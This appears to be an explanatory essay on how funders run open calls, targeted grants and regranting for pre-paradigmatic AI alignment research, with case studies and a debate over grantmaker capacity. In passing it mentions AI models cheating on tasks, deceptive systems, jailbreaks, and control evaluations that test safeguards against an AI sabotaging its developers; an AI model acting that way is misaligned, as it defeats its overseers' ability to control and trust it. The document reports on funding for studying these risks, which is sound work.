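# Open Calls and Targeted Grantmaking for Pre-Paradigmatic Alignment Research

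## Why alignment research is hard to fund well

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, including in situations they did not foresee and cannot easily check. Developers train today's systems on data and feedback instead of writing rules for them, so a system can learn a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it later. The wider field of AI safety also includes misuse, security and public policy. AI companies do a lot of alignment research in-house. University groups, nonprofits and independent researchers do much of the rest, and many of them depend on grants from foundations, wealthy individuals and governments.

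Those funders can wait for proposals or go looking for people. An open call is a public invitation to apply, open to people the funder does not know. If the funder sets the topics in advance, it is usually called a request for proposals (RFP). The UK government launched one in 2025, the Alignment Project, with £15 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. In targeted grantmaking, also called active grantmaking, the funder or people it trusts seek out the grantee. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field and known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, describes one such grant in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It approved $10 million, 12 days after the first conversation, to help the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute for mathematicians working on AI safety. In regranting, the funder gives other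 people budgets to make grants on their own judgement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose main backer is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gives around 40 people roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each to regrant, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest kept by Manifund, a platform that also makes grants.

Whichever route a proposal takes, someone has to judge whether the work is good. Unlike most sciences, parts of alignment research have few standards for reviewers to use.

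### Does alignment have a paradigm?

This condition is usually called "pre-paradigmatic", a term that comes from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that science does not advance by piling up facts. Jang explains in *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science* that Kuhn thought researchers work inside paradigms, shared frameworks of concepts, methods and standards that define what counts as legitimate work. Findings that the framework cannot explain accumulate until the field enters a crisis, and eventually a new paradigm replaces the old one. Kuhn called the periods between these upheavals "normal science". During them, the paradigm supplies scientists with puzzles and the tools to solve them, a point *Paradigms and theory choice in AI* takes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

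A field that has not yet reached its first paradigm has no agreed set of puzzles and tools. *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* relates Kuhn's view that research at this stage amounts to gathering facts more or less at random. This makes proposals hard for a funder to judge. In a mature field, a reviewer can ask whether a proposal takes on a recognised puzzle with recognised tools. In a pre-paradigmatic field, a low score might mean that the reviewer found a flaw, or only that the reviewer belongs to a different school from the applicant, and the funder cannot tell which from the score alone.

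Dovetail, a research group, calls both alignment in general and its own specialty, agent foundations, pre-paradigmatic. Agent foundations is the mostly mathematical study of what it means for something to have goals, hold beliefs and act on them. In *Pre-paradigmatic*, the group says that researchers in this specialty have no generally agreed set of concepts, theories or methods. They broadly agree on which phenomena need explaining but disagree about how to proceed.

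Others think the label "pre-paradigmatic" is out of date for much of the field. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), Lee Sharkey argued that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a trained neural network performs, already has a paradigm. In his account, the field has been through two "waves" of work within that paradigm and has recently entered a crisis, which in Kuhn's scheme only a field with a paradigm can do. *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* is more doubtful and uses a thought experiment from neuroscience, in which researchers study a microprocessor by knocking out parts and watching what fails. This does not reveal how the chip works, though engineers understand it completely, and interpretability researchers use a closely related method on neural networks. Both sides accept that researchers share techniques but disagree about how much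 understanding those techniques provide. A funder could therefore trust reviewers to judge whether an interpretability project is competent while doubting their judgment of whether it matters.

The most useful way of dividing up the field comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). His concern was how to evaluate research done by AI systems, but the same difficulties face anyone judging a human's proposal. He sorts work by how people check it:

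- Some work aims to improve a number, such as the rate at which a model cheats on its tasks.
- A lot of alignment research looks to him like normal science: researchers run experiments, argue over the interpretation, and can settle many of the arguments with further experiments.
- Conceptual research has neither experiments nor proofs to lean on. People think about it and argue, and there is no later moment at which they get to see the answer.

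Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of judging normal science but a weak record of judging conceptual work. He counts theories of agency, the identification of threats, overall strategies, and proposals that nobody can test yet as conceptual work. The boundary between the two shifts as AI models improve, and some once-theoretical questions about deceptive systems can now be studied experimentally. Judging empirical safety work is also complicated. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that mainstream AI research measures success by performance on shared benchmarks, whereas safety research aims to ensure that certain harms never happen, and average performance is poor evidence about rare disasters.

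In 2026, the label "pre-paradigmatic" fits only some of the work a funder will see. It still fits agent foundations and much other theory. Agent foundations now has a larger institutional home, as *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* announced that its researchers had formed a team at Resolution, a new nonprofit. The label also fits ideas imported from other disciplines, where the unsettled question is how they apply to AI. The Alignment Project funds work drawing on subjects including cognitive science, information theory and cryptography, in grants that typically run from £50,000 to £1 million, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. A cryptographer can check a cryptographic proof, but neither cryptography nor alignment research has an agreed test for whether the theorem bears on the behaviour of a trained neural network.

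People involved in funding alignment research also disagree about how much of the problem is left. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reported that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, is more pessimistic. He told Reed (2026) on the 80,000 Hours podcast that nobody has a strong argument that the AI companies' current plans will work, and his organisation is pursuing a portfolio of neglected bets. A funder who agrees with Dalrymple has much less reason to pay for unconventional theory than one who agrees with Irving.

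### Two errors, and what each costs

A funder can back work that turns out to be poor or reject work that would have been good. Funders are more likely to be embarrassed by the first mistake, because there is a record that someone took the money and produced little. When a rejected project never starts, there is usually no evidence that it would have been good. This difference alone would make most institutions too cautious.

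*Hits-based giving* (Karnofsky, 2016) set out the best-known argument for funding work that will probably fail. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, compared philanthropy to venture capital, where a few enormous successes make up for many failures. He wrote that he would support work more than 90% likely to fail if its expected value was high enough, and he considered a 10% chance of saving 5,000 lives as good a use of a million dollars as saving 500 lives for certain. He concluded that such a funder should not demand strong evidence in advance or defer to expert consensus, because an idea that already had both would probably have found money elsewhere.

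A grant that costs *c* and has a probability *p* of producing something worth *v* is worth making when *p* × *v* is greater than *c*. If success would be worth fifty times the cost, any chance above 2% is enough. A funder who insists on even odds would reject such a project if it had a 20% chance of success, even though its expected value is ten times its cost. Rejecting it gives up an expected net gain of 9*c*, whereas funding a project that fails loses *c*.

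When a funder has a fixed budget and money is short, each poor grant displaces another project, and the loss is whatever that project would have achieved. Accepting weaker proposals doesn't help such a funder, who needs to rank proposals better.

The other is the risk of harm. If the same project also has a 20% chance of doing damage worth fifty times its cost, its expected benefit is zero even before subtracting that cost. Karnofsky allowed for this by advising funders to consider the worst plausible case as well as the best. His historical examples help less here, because the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which fed into the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's support for the contraceptive pill are both successes picked in hindsight. They show that such hits occur, but not how often or what the failures cost.

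AI safety research may do harm, because a technique that makes a system better behaved may also make it more useful and speed up the race to build stronger ones. *What just happened?*, by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues that this is roughly what happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. Researchers worked on it in the name of alignment, and OpenAI used it in ChatGPT, whose launch drew many billions of dollars into AI. The researcher does not claim to be sure that the acceleration was bad for the world. Paul Christiano, one of the method's pioneers, has replied that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on good example dialogues instead. The case is more about research inside companies than about grants, but a grant for similar work would run the same risk. According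 to Manifund, SFF took this kind of risk seriously enough in 2026 to ask a panel of outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose balance of good and harm was in dispute. Its main round recommended 115 grants.

The case for hits-based giving is therefore strongest when a failed project loses only the grant money. That is nearly true of a year's salary for a theorist whose ideas may come to nothing, but a large engineering project on frontier models may well do harm beyond the lost money.

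### Who pays in 2026

Manifund's bulletin, last updated on 1 November 2026, is the most complete public list of funders. Many of its numbers are best guesses, and the 2026 column mixes estimates with targets and funders' forecasts.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Estimate; no list of grantees published |
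| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Target on a hiring page since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Its own upper limit |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100M | Its own plan, from a job posting |
| SFF | $35M | $64M | Main round, as recommended |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Its own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M (estimate) | $40M | Private communication to Manifund |
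| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | about $0 | $11M | Projected from the year to 1 November |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not given | about $10M | Estimate from a multi-year pledge |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Projected from the year to 1 November |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2M | $4M | Money left when the old fund closed |

The columns add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, with some money counted twice. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the 2026 total. The funders are also less independent than they appear. Dustin Moskovitz, the main source of Coefficient Giving's money, put $29 million into SFF's 2026 round. He and Tallinn both fund Lightcone Commons, which runs a version of SFF's S-process, a procedure for combining several evaluators' rankings.

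Not all of this funding is for alignment research, either. Coefficient Giving says it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024. Transformer, which Coefficient Giving also funds, counted only about $12 million of the funder's spending that year as technical alignment and oversight. The two figures measure different things, but the gap between them is a reason not to read the table as a budget for research that is pre-paradigmatic in Kuhn's sense.

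Far more money may be coming. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three streams of giving that depend on the share price:

- The company's Public Benefit Fund holds 5% of its stock, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, and has no timetable for paying it out.
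- Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in shares, which the company will match with roughly $53 billion more, at a price of $95 a share.
- The seven founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, or $112 billion at the listing price, but the pledges are not legally binding.

Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, found charities for causes from global health to animal welfare hoping for a portion. No one knows how much will reach AI safety. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* describes a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, which put new giving from the wealth of Anthropic and OpenAI at around $37 billion a year. Five per cent of that would equal the total of the 2026 column. TNW also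 notes that if AI shares fall, the budget for scrutinising AI companies falls with them.

Staff time is already a tighter constraint than money. Coefficient Giving says it is limited mainly by staff time and expects to keep rejecting many proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on its most important bets. Manifund's staffing estimates for the thirteen funders add up to about 140 full-time equivalents, including support staff, or about $13 million of expected 2026 grants per full-time equivalent. The Tactical Opportunities Fund has about one person for its $40 million.

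One way to save grantmakers' time is to make larger grants. Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient Giving has made in its work on global catastrophic risks date from 2026. A large grant can take fewer staff hours per dollar to investigate than a small one, but it suits organisations that can absorb the money, and a lone researcher with an odd idea may need only a year's salary. Coefficient Giving has delegated a little of this smaller grantmaking through its largest AI safety grant, $160 million to Resolution. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant includes a small budget for regranting to alignment researchers elsewhere.

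## Running an open call

The Alignment Project is a 2025 UK government open call run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation within the government. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. About one in eight applications was shortlisted and nearly three in five of those were funded, so the overall success rate was about 7.5%.

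The odds of being funded improved after applications closed, because new contributions raised the original £15 million to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. At that average, the original sum would have paid for 33 projects. OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million of the new money, said that it had no influence on the selection and that its grant paid for more of the proposals reviewers had already vetted. One advantage of an open call is that other donors can fund proposals from the vetted pool without repeating the review.

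### Writing the scope

The funder first has to describe the research it wants, which takes a lot of work. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team told candidates for a junior grantmaking fellowship that a single section of a request for proposals usually involves a long literature review and conversations with many outside experts (MATS, *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*). In 2025, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, the funder issued a call that described 21 research areas. It planned to spend about $40 million over five months on grants of $50,000 to $5 million (Open Philanthropy, *Request for Proposals*, 2025).

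Open Philanthropy starred the eight areas it was especially eager to fund, including control evaluations, which test whether safeguards would hold if an AI system were trying to sabotage its developers. It marked three others with a dagger and encouraged applicants to choose a different area if they could. These three were language models designed to be easier to understand, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems.

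Most of the daggers marked work that is still pre-paradigmatic. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide to the 21 areas, placed research on the nature of agency under the conceptual heading. The funder wrote that such topics had attracted more intellectual interest than their tractability justified, and that it "may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals". Anyone proposing a new approach to superintelligence needed a strong track record in a difficult field with little feedback and a good argument that the central problems could be solved.

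A funder that cannot tell good theory from bad has a reason to set a high bar, but a high bar can also deter people from applying. An outsider with an unusual theory of agency could read the guide, conclude that the chances were poor and do something else, and no count of rejections would include them. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list favoured areas its evaluators knew and was not a ranking of what mattered most, and it expected to fund some work outside the list.

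The choice of reviewers therefore partly determines what a call can ask for. Jake Mendel, who joined the team from theoretical research, discussed this in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025). A colleague commented under the post that without Mendel the team would have made fewer and less useful grants in interpretability and theory. Another commenter, who had been critical of the funder, thought most of its grantmakers still lacked a good model of the hard parts of alignment. The two disagree about how well the team is doing, but both think one more hire with the right background would change what the team funds.

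Mendel also argued that grantmakers elicit proposals as well as judge them, partly by writing calls that describe the research they want. This supports including a detailed list of problems in the call, because a machine learning researcher who has never worked on safety can find one to work on, along with key papers and example projects. But with that much detail, many of the proposals will probably resemble the examples.

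UK AISI instead organised its list under two broad questions: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. Its *Our priority research areas* grouped narrower problems under these questions by academic discipline, so that researchers could go straight to their own field. UK AISI also invited projects that addressed either question without matching a listed problem. It said in its Alignment Forum announcement that it had deliberately chosen areas that the AI safety community underrated.

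Some of the funded researchers come from well outside that community. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying mechanism and information design, the study of how rules, incentives and access to information shape behaviour. Part of their project is about what an AI system should remember. Developers can build a system to forget things, which may let them shape its behaviour in ways that have no equivalent in human institutions.

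Stanford physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a neural network during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but which of many possible solutions they will reach is hard to predict. Silverstein helped develop an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour is meant to follow a known probability distribution. The project will test it at a meaningful scale and examine whether the added predictability can help steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions.

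The grouping by discipline plausibly helped attract these applicants, though no one knows who would have applied to a differently written call. The Alignment Project brought in researchers from outside alignment, but these examples are senior academics at famous universities, so they provide little evidence of how it would treat someone from outside academia.

A funder can also run an open call without listing research areas. ACX Grants, run by Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten, received 654 applications in 2025 and funded 42, or 6.4% (Alexander, 2025, *ACX Grants Results 2025*). The grants went to projects as different as genetically engineered corn, asteroid hunting and training language models to report accurately on their own decisions. One $5,000 grant paid for computing to generate about 5,000 novels in which AI turns out well, in the hope that future models will train on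 them. That idea would probably not have fitted any of Open Philanthropy's 21 areas.

A funder who leaves out the list saves work at the start but must later find people who can judge whatever arrives. Scott Alexander recruited volunteer experts in biology, health, animal welfare, forecasting, economic development and AI. Some good ideas still went unfunded because the evaluators could not examine them in enough depth to feel comfortable funding them.

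A call can also be open to newcomers but narrow in subject. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $10 million in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, with applications due in February 2024. OpenAI required no experience in alignment and said it was actively looking for people new to the field. It was particularly interested in a few directions, such as interpretability and using AI to help people evaluate other AI systems' work. This kind of call suits a funder that thinks it knows the right problems and needs more people to work on them.

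### Expressions of interest and the shortlist

Most applicants to a popular call will be rejected, so many funders ask for a short expression of interest first. Open Philanthropy asked for 300 words and aimed to reply within two weeks. It urged people to apply even if they were unsure whether they would accept a grant, partly to find out how much demand there was.

A form this short is quick to write and read, but it suits familiar ideas better than strange ones. An expert can fill in the missing argument for a new control evaluation. For an unfamiliar theory, 300 words may be enough to state the claim but not to explain why an obvious objection fails. A funder could allow more space, perhaps only for proposals outside its listed topics, though reviewers would then have more to read.

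The funder also has to choose between a fixed deadline and a rolling process. Open Philanthropy judged applications as they came in, so early applicants got early answers, but it warned that its bar would rise for late proposals as staff moved to other work. UK AISI used a fixed deadline, which lets a funder compare all the applications at once but means they all arrive together. The official notice for *The Alignment Project* set a deadline of 10 September 2025 and a results date of 17 September. To keep to that timetable, staff would have had to process about 115 applications a day.

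UK AISI judged applications on five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capacity of the team. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) states that a successful application had to pass all five. A proposal with an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests would have only a 33% chance of passing them all. Real criteria overlap, so the actual chance would be higher, but a very original proposal still could not make up for failing on feasibility, as it could if reviewers added up the scores.

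Two of the criteria, actionability and capacity, are awkward for early theory. UK AISI described actionability as producing outputs that are clear, tangible and relevant to real needs, but a theorist may not know for years whether a result is useful. Capacity depends partly on past work. The official notice welcomed people just beginning to explore alignment, but UK AISI told career changers who asked about their chances that approval was less likely without evidence of having delivered work in the field.

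Rejected applicants received no individual feedback. Spending even half an hour on comments for each of the roughly 700 who missed the shortlist would have taken about 350 hours. Without feedback, though, an outsider cannot tell whether the reviewers found a mistake, misunderstood the idea or preferred something else.

### Full proposals, review and the award

UK AISI gave each shortlisted applicant a research sponsor, an adviser who spent three to four weeks helping them turn the expression of interest into a full proposal. Sponsors could suggest changes to the method, budget and scope. This probably helps people like the economists most, since they know their own subject but may not know what an alignment researcher will ask. It also takes a lot of experts' time, and it didn't reach anyone with a good idea whose first 'clumsy' description failed to make the shortlist.

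A sponsor who has spent weeks improving a proposal may start to champion it. UK AISI therefore kept sponsors off the panel that assessed full proposals, and a separate selection board made the final decisions. But sponsors also reviewed the expressions of interest, so they helped decide which proposals the panel would see. Excluding sponsors also has a drawback, because the sponsor may be the only person who has had time to understand an unusual proposal, and reviewers new to it often disagree with one another.

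Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in a small field, because excluding everyone with a connection to an applicant would leave a funder with few qualified advisers. One of the 60 grants went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. UK AISI also lists Bengio among the expert advisers who guide the project's direction and research focus. Advisers do not necessarily vote on grants, and UK AISI required staff to consider conflicts from the first stage onwards.

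The terms of the award also affect who can take part. Lead applicants to the Alignment Project needed an employment contract with an eligible organisation, so most PhD students could not lead a project, although they could join a team. UK AISI said it would usually pair independent researchers with an organisation that could receive the money. It normally paid monthly in arrears, after reports on agreed milestones, so the host had to cover the costs first, which is easy for a university but may be hard for a new two-person nonprofit.

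Milestones protect public money and make it easier to stop a failing project. They suit an experiment with a known sequence of steps better than a theoretical project whose direction may change after a month. Open Philanthropy's call covered a wider range of arrangements, from small payments for computing to general support for an organisation, and accepted applications from graduate students.

### What applying costs

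Applicants do much of the work in an open call, and none of it appears in the funder's accounts. In *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, Gross and Bergstrom (2019) cite a survey of leading US universities in which academics spent 8% of their working time preparing grant proposals, equal to 19% of the time they had for research. They then used the economic theory of contests to work out how much of a grant programme's value this effort might consume.

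In their model, each researcher has an idea of scientific value *v*, which the funder cannot observe. The funder sees only the strength of the written proposal, *x*, and has enough money for a share *p* of the researchers. Stronger proposals take more effort, though good ideas are easier to write up than poor ones. The cost of that effort, *c*(*v*, *x*), is the science the researcher could have done instead. A fraction *k* of it is not wasted, because writing a proposal sharpens the idea. Winning may also bring a private reward, *v*₀, such as a promotion. Each researcher chooses *x* to maximise

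(*v*₀ + *v*) × *η*(*x*) − (1 − *k*) × *c*(*v*, *x*),

where *η*(*x*) is the chance that a proposal of strength *x* gets funded.

The result is easiest to see when reviewers rank proposals perfectly and there are no private rewards. Researchers whose ideas are above some cut-off value apply and win, while the rest stay out. The winners must all write proposals strong enough to deter the people just below the cut-off. If less effort were required, some of those people would compete and push the standard back up. For the winner exactly at the cut-off, the wasted effort is therefore worth as much as the research the grant pays for. Winners with better ideas need less effort, so their research is worth more than the effort they waste. As grants become scarcer, the remaining winners become more alike and that difference shrinks.

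Gross and Bergstrom illustrate their model with example values. With those values, perfect review and no private rewards, their formulas imply that wasted effort equals about 58% of the value of the funded research when there is money for 45% of researchers, and about 78% when there is money for only 15%. The values do not come from data, so the increase matters more than the exact percentages. Private rewards add to the waste, because researchers put in more effort but the same ideas win. If few grants are available, the programme can then do more harm to science than good.

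Imperfect review reduces the waste in this model, because applicants gain less from polishing a strong proposal when reviewers struggle to tell strong proposals apart. Gross and Bergstrom note that their results apply best to long-running competitions, where researchers have learned what it takes to win. The Alignment Project was in its first round and had no past success rates to give applicants, so some may have put in far too much work for a 7.5% chance, and others too little.

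A two-stage call should reduce the total. The table below compares two ways of handling 800 applicants, 101 of whom make the shortlist in the two-stage version. All the hours per item are assumptions.

| Task | Hours each | One stage | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing expressions of interest | 15 | 0 | 12,000 |
| Writing full proposals | 100 | 80,000 | 10,100 |
| Reading expressions of interest | 1 | 0 | 800 |
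| Helping shortlisted applicants | 10 | 0 | 1,010 |
| Reviewing full proposals | 12 | 9,600 | 1,212 |
| **Total** | | **89,600** | **25,122** |

Applicants spend 80,000 hours on the one-stage call, or about 47 working years at 1,700 hours a year. They spend 22,100 hours, or 13 working years, on the two-stage call. With 60 grants to give, applicant time per grant falls from about 1,330 hours to about 370. The funder also saves time, even after counting the sponsors' hours.

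The weak point is the assumption that applicants will spend only 15 hours on the first stage. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, effort depends on the value and number of grants, not on the application's format. They give two examples that fit this prediction. In 2012, two divisions of the US National Science Foundation replaced two one-stage competitions a year with a single two-stage one, but applicants' total workload did not fall meaningfully, and the foundation later dropped the system. In 2014, Australia's medical research council halved the length of an application form, but researchers spent more time on their applications.

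Gross and Bergstrom acknowledge that these are two anecdotes, and the American reform changed the number of deadlines as well as the number of stages. A strict 300-word limit probably restrains effort better than halving a long form, although an applicant can still spend weeks deciding what to include. Expressions of interest would also have to take about 87 hours each before the two-stage call in the table took more of applicants' combined time than the one-stage call.

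An easy first stage can also attract more people. If each applicant spent 15 hours on it and the shortlist stayed the same size, about 4,660 applicants would use up the 80,000 hours. The Alignment Project received nearly six times fewer applications than that, but application numbers are growing. If the number of grants stays the same, more applicants also means a lower chance for each, so a funder that encourages everyone to apply should publish its success rates.

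Less of applicants' work is wasted if they can reuse rejected proposals. UK AISI told applicants that they could revise and resubmit theirs in a later round, and when it announced the 60 winners it said that the next round would open in summer 2026. It later wrote in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to run other academic grant programmes. More than 700 unsuccessful applicants thus lost the most obvious place to send a revised proposal. Established alignment researchers may know other funders to approach, but the call had also gone out to people in other disciplines who had never considered the subject.

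## Finding grantees directly

On 25 January 2026, Coefficient Giving closed its open call on AI governance, which covers laws, company policies and international agreements to reduce risks from AI. The funder was pleased with the projects it had found through the call and had hoped to keep it open indefinitely. But it wanted staff to spend more time working out what the field lacked and getting someone to build it. More proactive grantmaking was one of its goals for the year, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

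In May 2026, Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the governance team, explained more of the reasoning in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (posted as lukeprog). He wrote that many important gaps had attracted no good applications, and that he expected powerful AI sooner than he used to, which gave him more reason not to wait. Creating new grantees had gone well so far, but it "requires far more staff capacity per dollar moved" than handling applications or renewing grants, and the team did not have enough people to do both.

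This decision concerned governance work, not alignment theory. The funder's technical safety team, which made more than $150 million of grants in 2025, has not given up on open calls, and MATS lists drafting part of a future one among the possible tasks for its junior fellows. Governance work is also often easier to specify in advance. A governance funder can notice that nobody publishes a credible scorecard of AI companies and describe one in fairly full detail before knowing who would run it. In alignment theory, what's missing is often an idea no one has had yet, which a funder can't specify.

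### From a gap to a grant

Muehlhauser's examples of gaps include the scorecard, more specialised outside auditors for AI companies, and technology for verifying international agreements. Before looking for someone to run such a project, staff have to decide whether it is worthwhile. The technical team does this by writing up how important, neglected and tractable the project is, and by interviewing outside experts.

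Grantmakers who seek out grantees also have to turn a complaint about the field into a job that a particular person could accept. For example, a grantmaker who thinks there are too few auditors could offer a founder $3 million to run a ten-person organisation for its first two years, testing whether AI companies' monitoring works.

Funders find founders mostly through conversation, often with people who already have good jobs. Coefficient Giving thinks many staff at frontier AI companies could have more impact by starting their own projects. Those who accept may want to change the funder's plan. Coefficient Giving suggests initiatives for Project Tailwind, its 2026 call for founders, but in the call's *Frequently Asked Questions* it invites founders to pitch something better and expects the best of them to have strong opinions.

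Funding usually comes in stages, because nobody can tell from a few conversations whether a new organisation will work. Tailwind starts with $200,000 to $2 million for 9 to 18 months, to develop an idea and build a team. The next stage is $2 million to $20 million, and founders can ask for it after three months if things are going well. Resolution's $160 million grant for alignment research is partly conditional instead. The funder has committed $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing the work needs.

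Resolution and Jacob Tsimerman's institute for mathematicians are evidence that direct grants can fund work on alignment theory. Resolution alone received several times as much as all the projects in UK AISI's open call combined. Its grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) dates the nonprofit's founding to June and the announcement to the week of 10 July, so the talks must have begun before the organisation formally existed. It is unclear who approached whom in either case, so neither is certainly an example of headhunting.

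In Tsimerman's case, the gap was a shortage of people, since few top mathematicians work on AI safety. The funder did not need to know which theorems they should prove. According to Hemmadi (2026), the Mathematical AI Safety Institute will develop precise, reusable methods for quantifying AI's risks, which leaves its researchers a lot of freedom. A funder of theory can apparently back a person and a broad direction even when it could not have specified the project.

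### Nominations, and ideas without a founder

A funder without time for a search can ask experts to name good researchers. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research, runs such a programme with $12 million from Open Philanthropy. It explains in *Grantmaking* that limited evaluation capacity means it can only consider researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record, though it plans to launch public calls. As in headhunting, researchers cannot put themselves forward, but FAR.AI does not have to start from a gap or design a project to fill it.

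FAR.AI lists four grants, all to researchers at universities. One is for making models more secure against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Another is for studying how a superhuman system's decisions could be explained, using chess and Go, where AI already outplays people. An unknown theorist would first have to impress a nominator, and these largely empirical projects are little evidence of whether nominators would back conceptual work.

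An ordinary application requires one person to spot a problem, design a project and carry it out, but someone who is good at spotting problems may be bad at running projects. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, tries to separate these jobs in its Launch Sequence, a call for projects that prepare the world for advanced AI. Anyone can send IFP a pitch of 200 to 400 words without offering to lead the project. If IFP likes the idea, it pays an author $10,000 and helps them develop it into a plan of under 2,000 words over 8 to 14 weeks. A proposer who prefers to let someone else write the plan gets $1,000 if IFP publishes it.

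IFP then helps find funders and, if necessary, a project lead. According to IFP's *The Launch Sequence*, people who want to found something but have no idea of their own can join a talent database.

The first round, in 2025, had 16 proposals from invited authors. One idea inspired a billion-dollar programme at the US National Science Foundation, and another became the basis for a philanthropic fund that buys technical documents from biotech companies. But where IFP names the people building a project, they are the people who proposed it. Herbie Bradley, for example, wrote the plan for removing a common class of security flaws from open-source code, then won grants to explore founding a nonprofit to carry it out. The newer call has been open for less than a year, so it is too early to know how often a stranger will successfully take over someone else's plan.

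Atlas Computing is drawing up a list of important, neglected problems related to powerful AI, with possible solutions and the skills each would need. It wants to make it easy for a small group of specialists to get started, whether in a start-up, an AI company, a nonprofit or a government. Atlas does much of the searching itself, whereas IFP buys ideas from outsiders one at a time.

Both schemes depend on ideas that someone other than their originator can carry out. That probably includes software for monitoring AI agents, one of the projects IFP has asked for, but probably not an unfinished theory of agency, since much of what makes it promising may still be in its author's head.

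### The argument over staff time

Muehlhauser wrote his post to recruit grantmakers. He estimated that each new hire would move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. He wrote that without that hire, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

On 17 May, Scott Alexander replied that he could not see how this was consistent with SFF's existence. SFF temporarily hires people, sometimes including him, to investigate for a month or two and then move millions of dollars to organisations that seem good and short of money. He named five that he thought could absorb another $10 million, including METR and Apollo, which test AI models for dangerous behaviour. He argued that either SFF's method worked and Coefficient Giving could use it too, or grantmaking was too hard for that and SFF was doing more harm than good and should stop.

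Muehlhauser answered the next day. Coefficient Giving could like an organisation that still needed money, he wrote, for several reasons:

- The organisation might be trying to find other funders, so as not to depend on one.
- The extra work might be worth doing but fall below Coefficient Giving's bar.
- Its needs might have grown since its last grant, and staff could not recheck every grantee every few months.
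- It might be in the queue for a renewal that nobody had time to investigate.

He also expected his team to spend most of its new staff time on strategy and on creating organisations. As far as he knew, nearly all of SFF's grants were responses to applications, which take much less time.

This resolves most of the puzzle, because the two funders are largely doing different jobs. Alexander also leaves out a middle case between "easy" and "harmful", in which quick grants do good on average but a slower search finds something much better. Part of his objection still holds, though, because by Muehlhauser's own account some good organisations were waiting in a queue, and time spent looking for founders could have gone to them. Coefficient Giving is betting that a new organisation is worth more per staff hour than a bigger budget for an existing one. It may well be right, but Muehlhauser offered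 no figures, only his view that the approach had been a strong success.

Aaron Scher made this point in the same thread in July. He wrote that he would want much more evidence that active grantmaking works before taking such a job, and he guessed that it is very hard, like most attempts to build up a field. He thought the field had plenty of money but few strong applicants, in which case grantmakers might do more good by leaving to work on safety directly, or by funding ordinary training and recruitment. A reply listed several possible successes but gave no results for any of them.

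Another commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, doubted that grantmakers were scarce. He guessed that there were about 1,400 people working full-time on AI safety and 50 full-time grantmakers, or one for every 28. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the first number was probably too low and that the ratio was the wrong measure, since much of the job is recruiting people who don't yet work on safety. That is a fair answer if the recruiting succeeds, which leads back to Scher's question.

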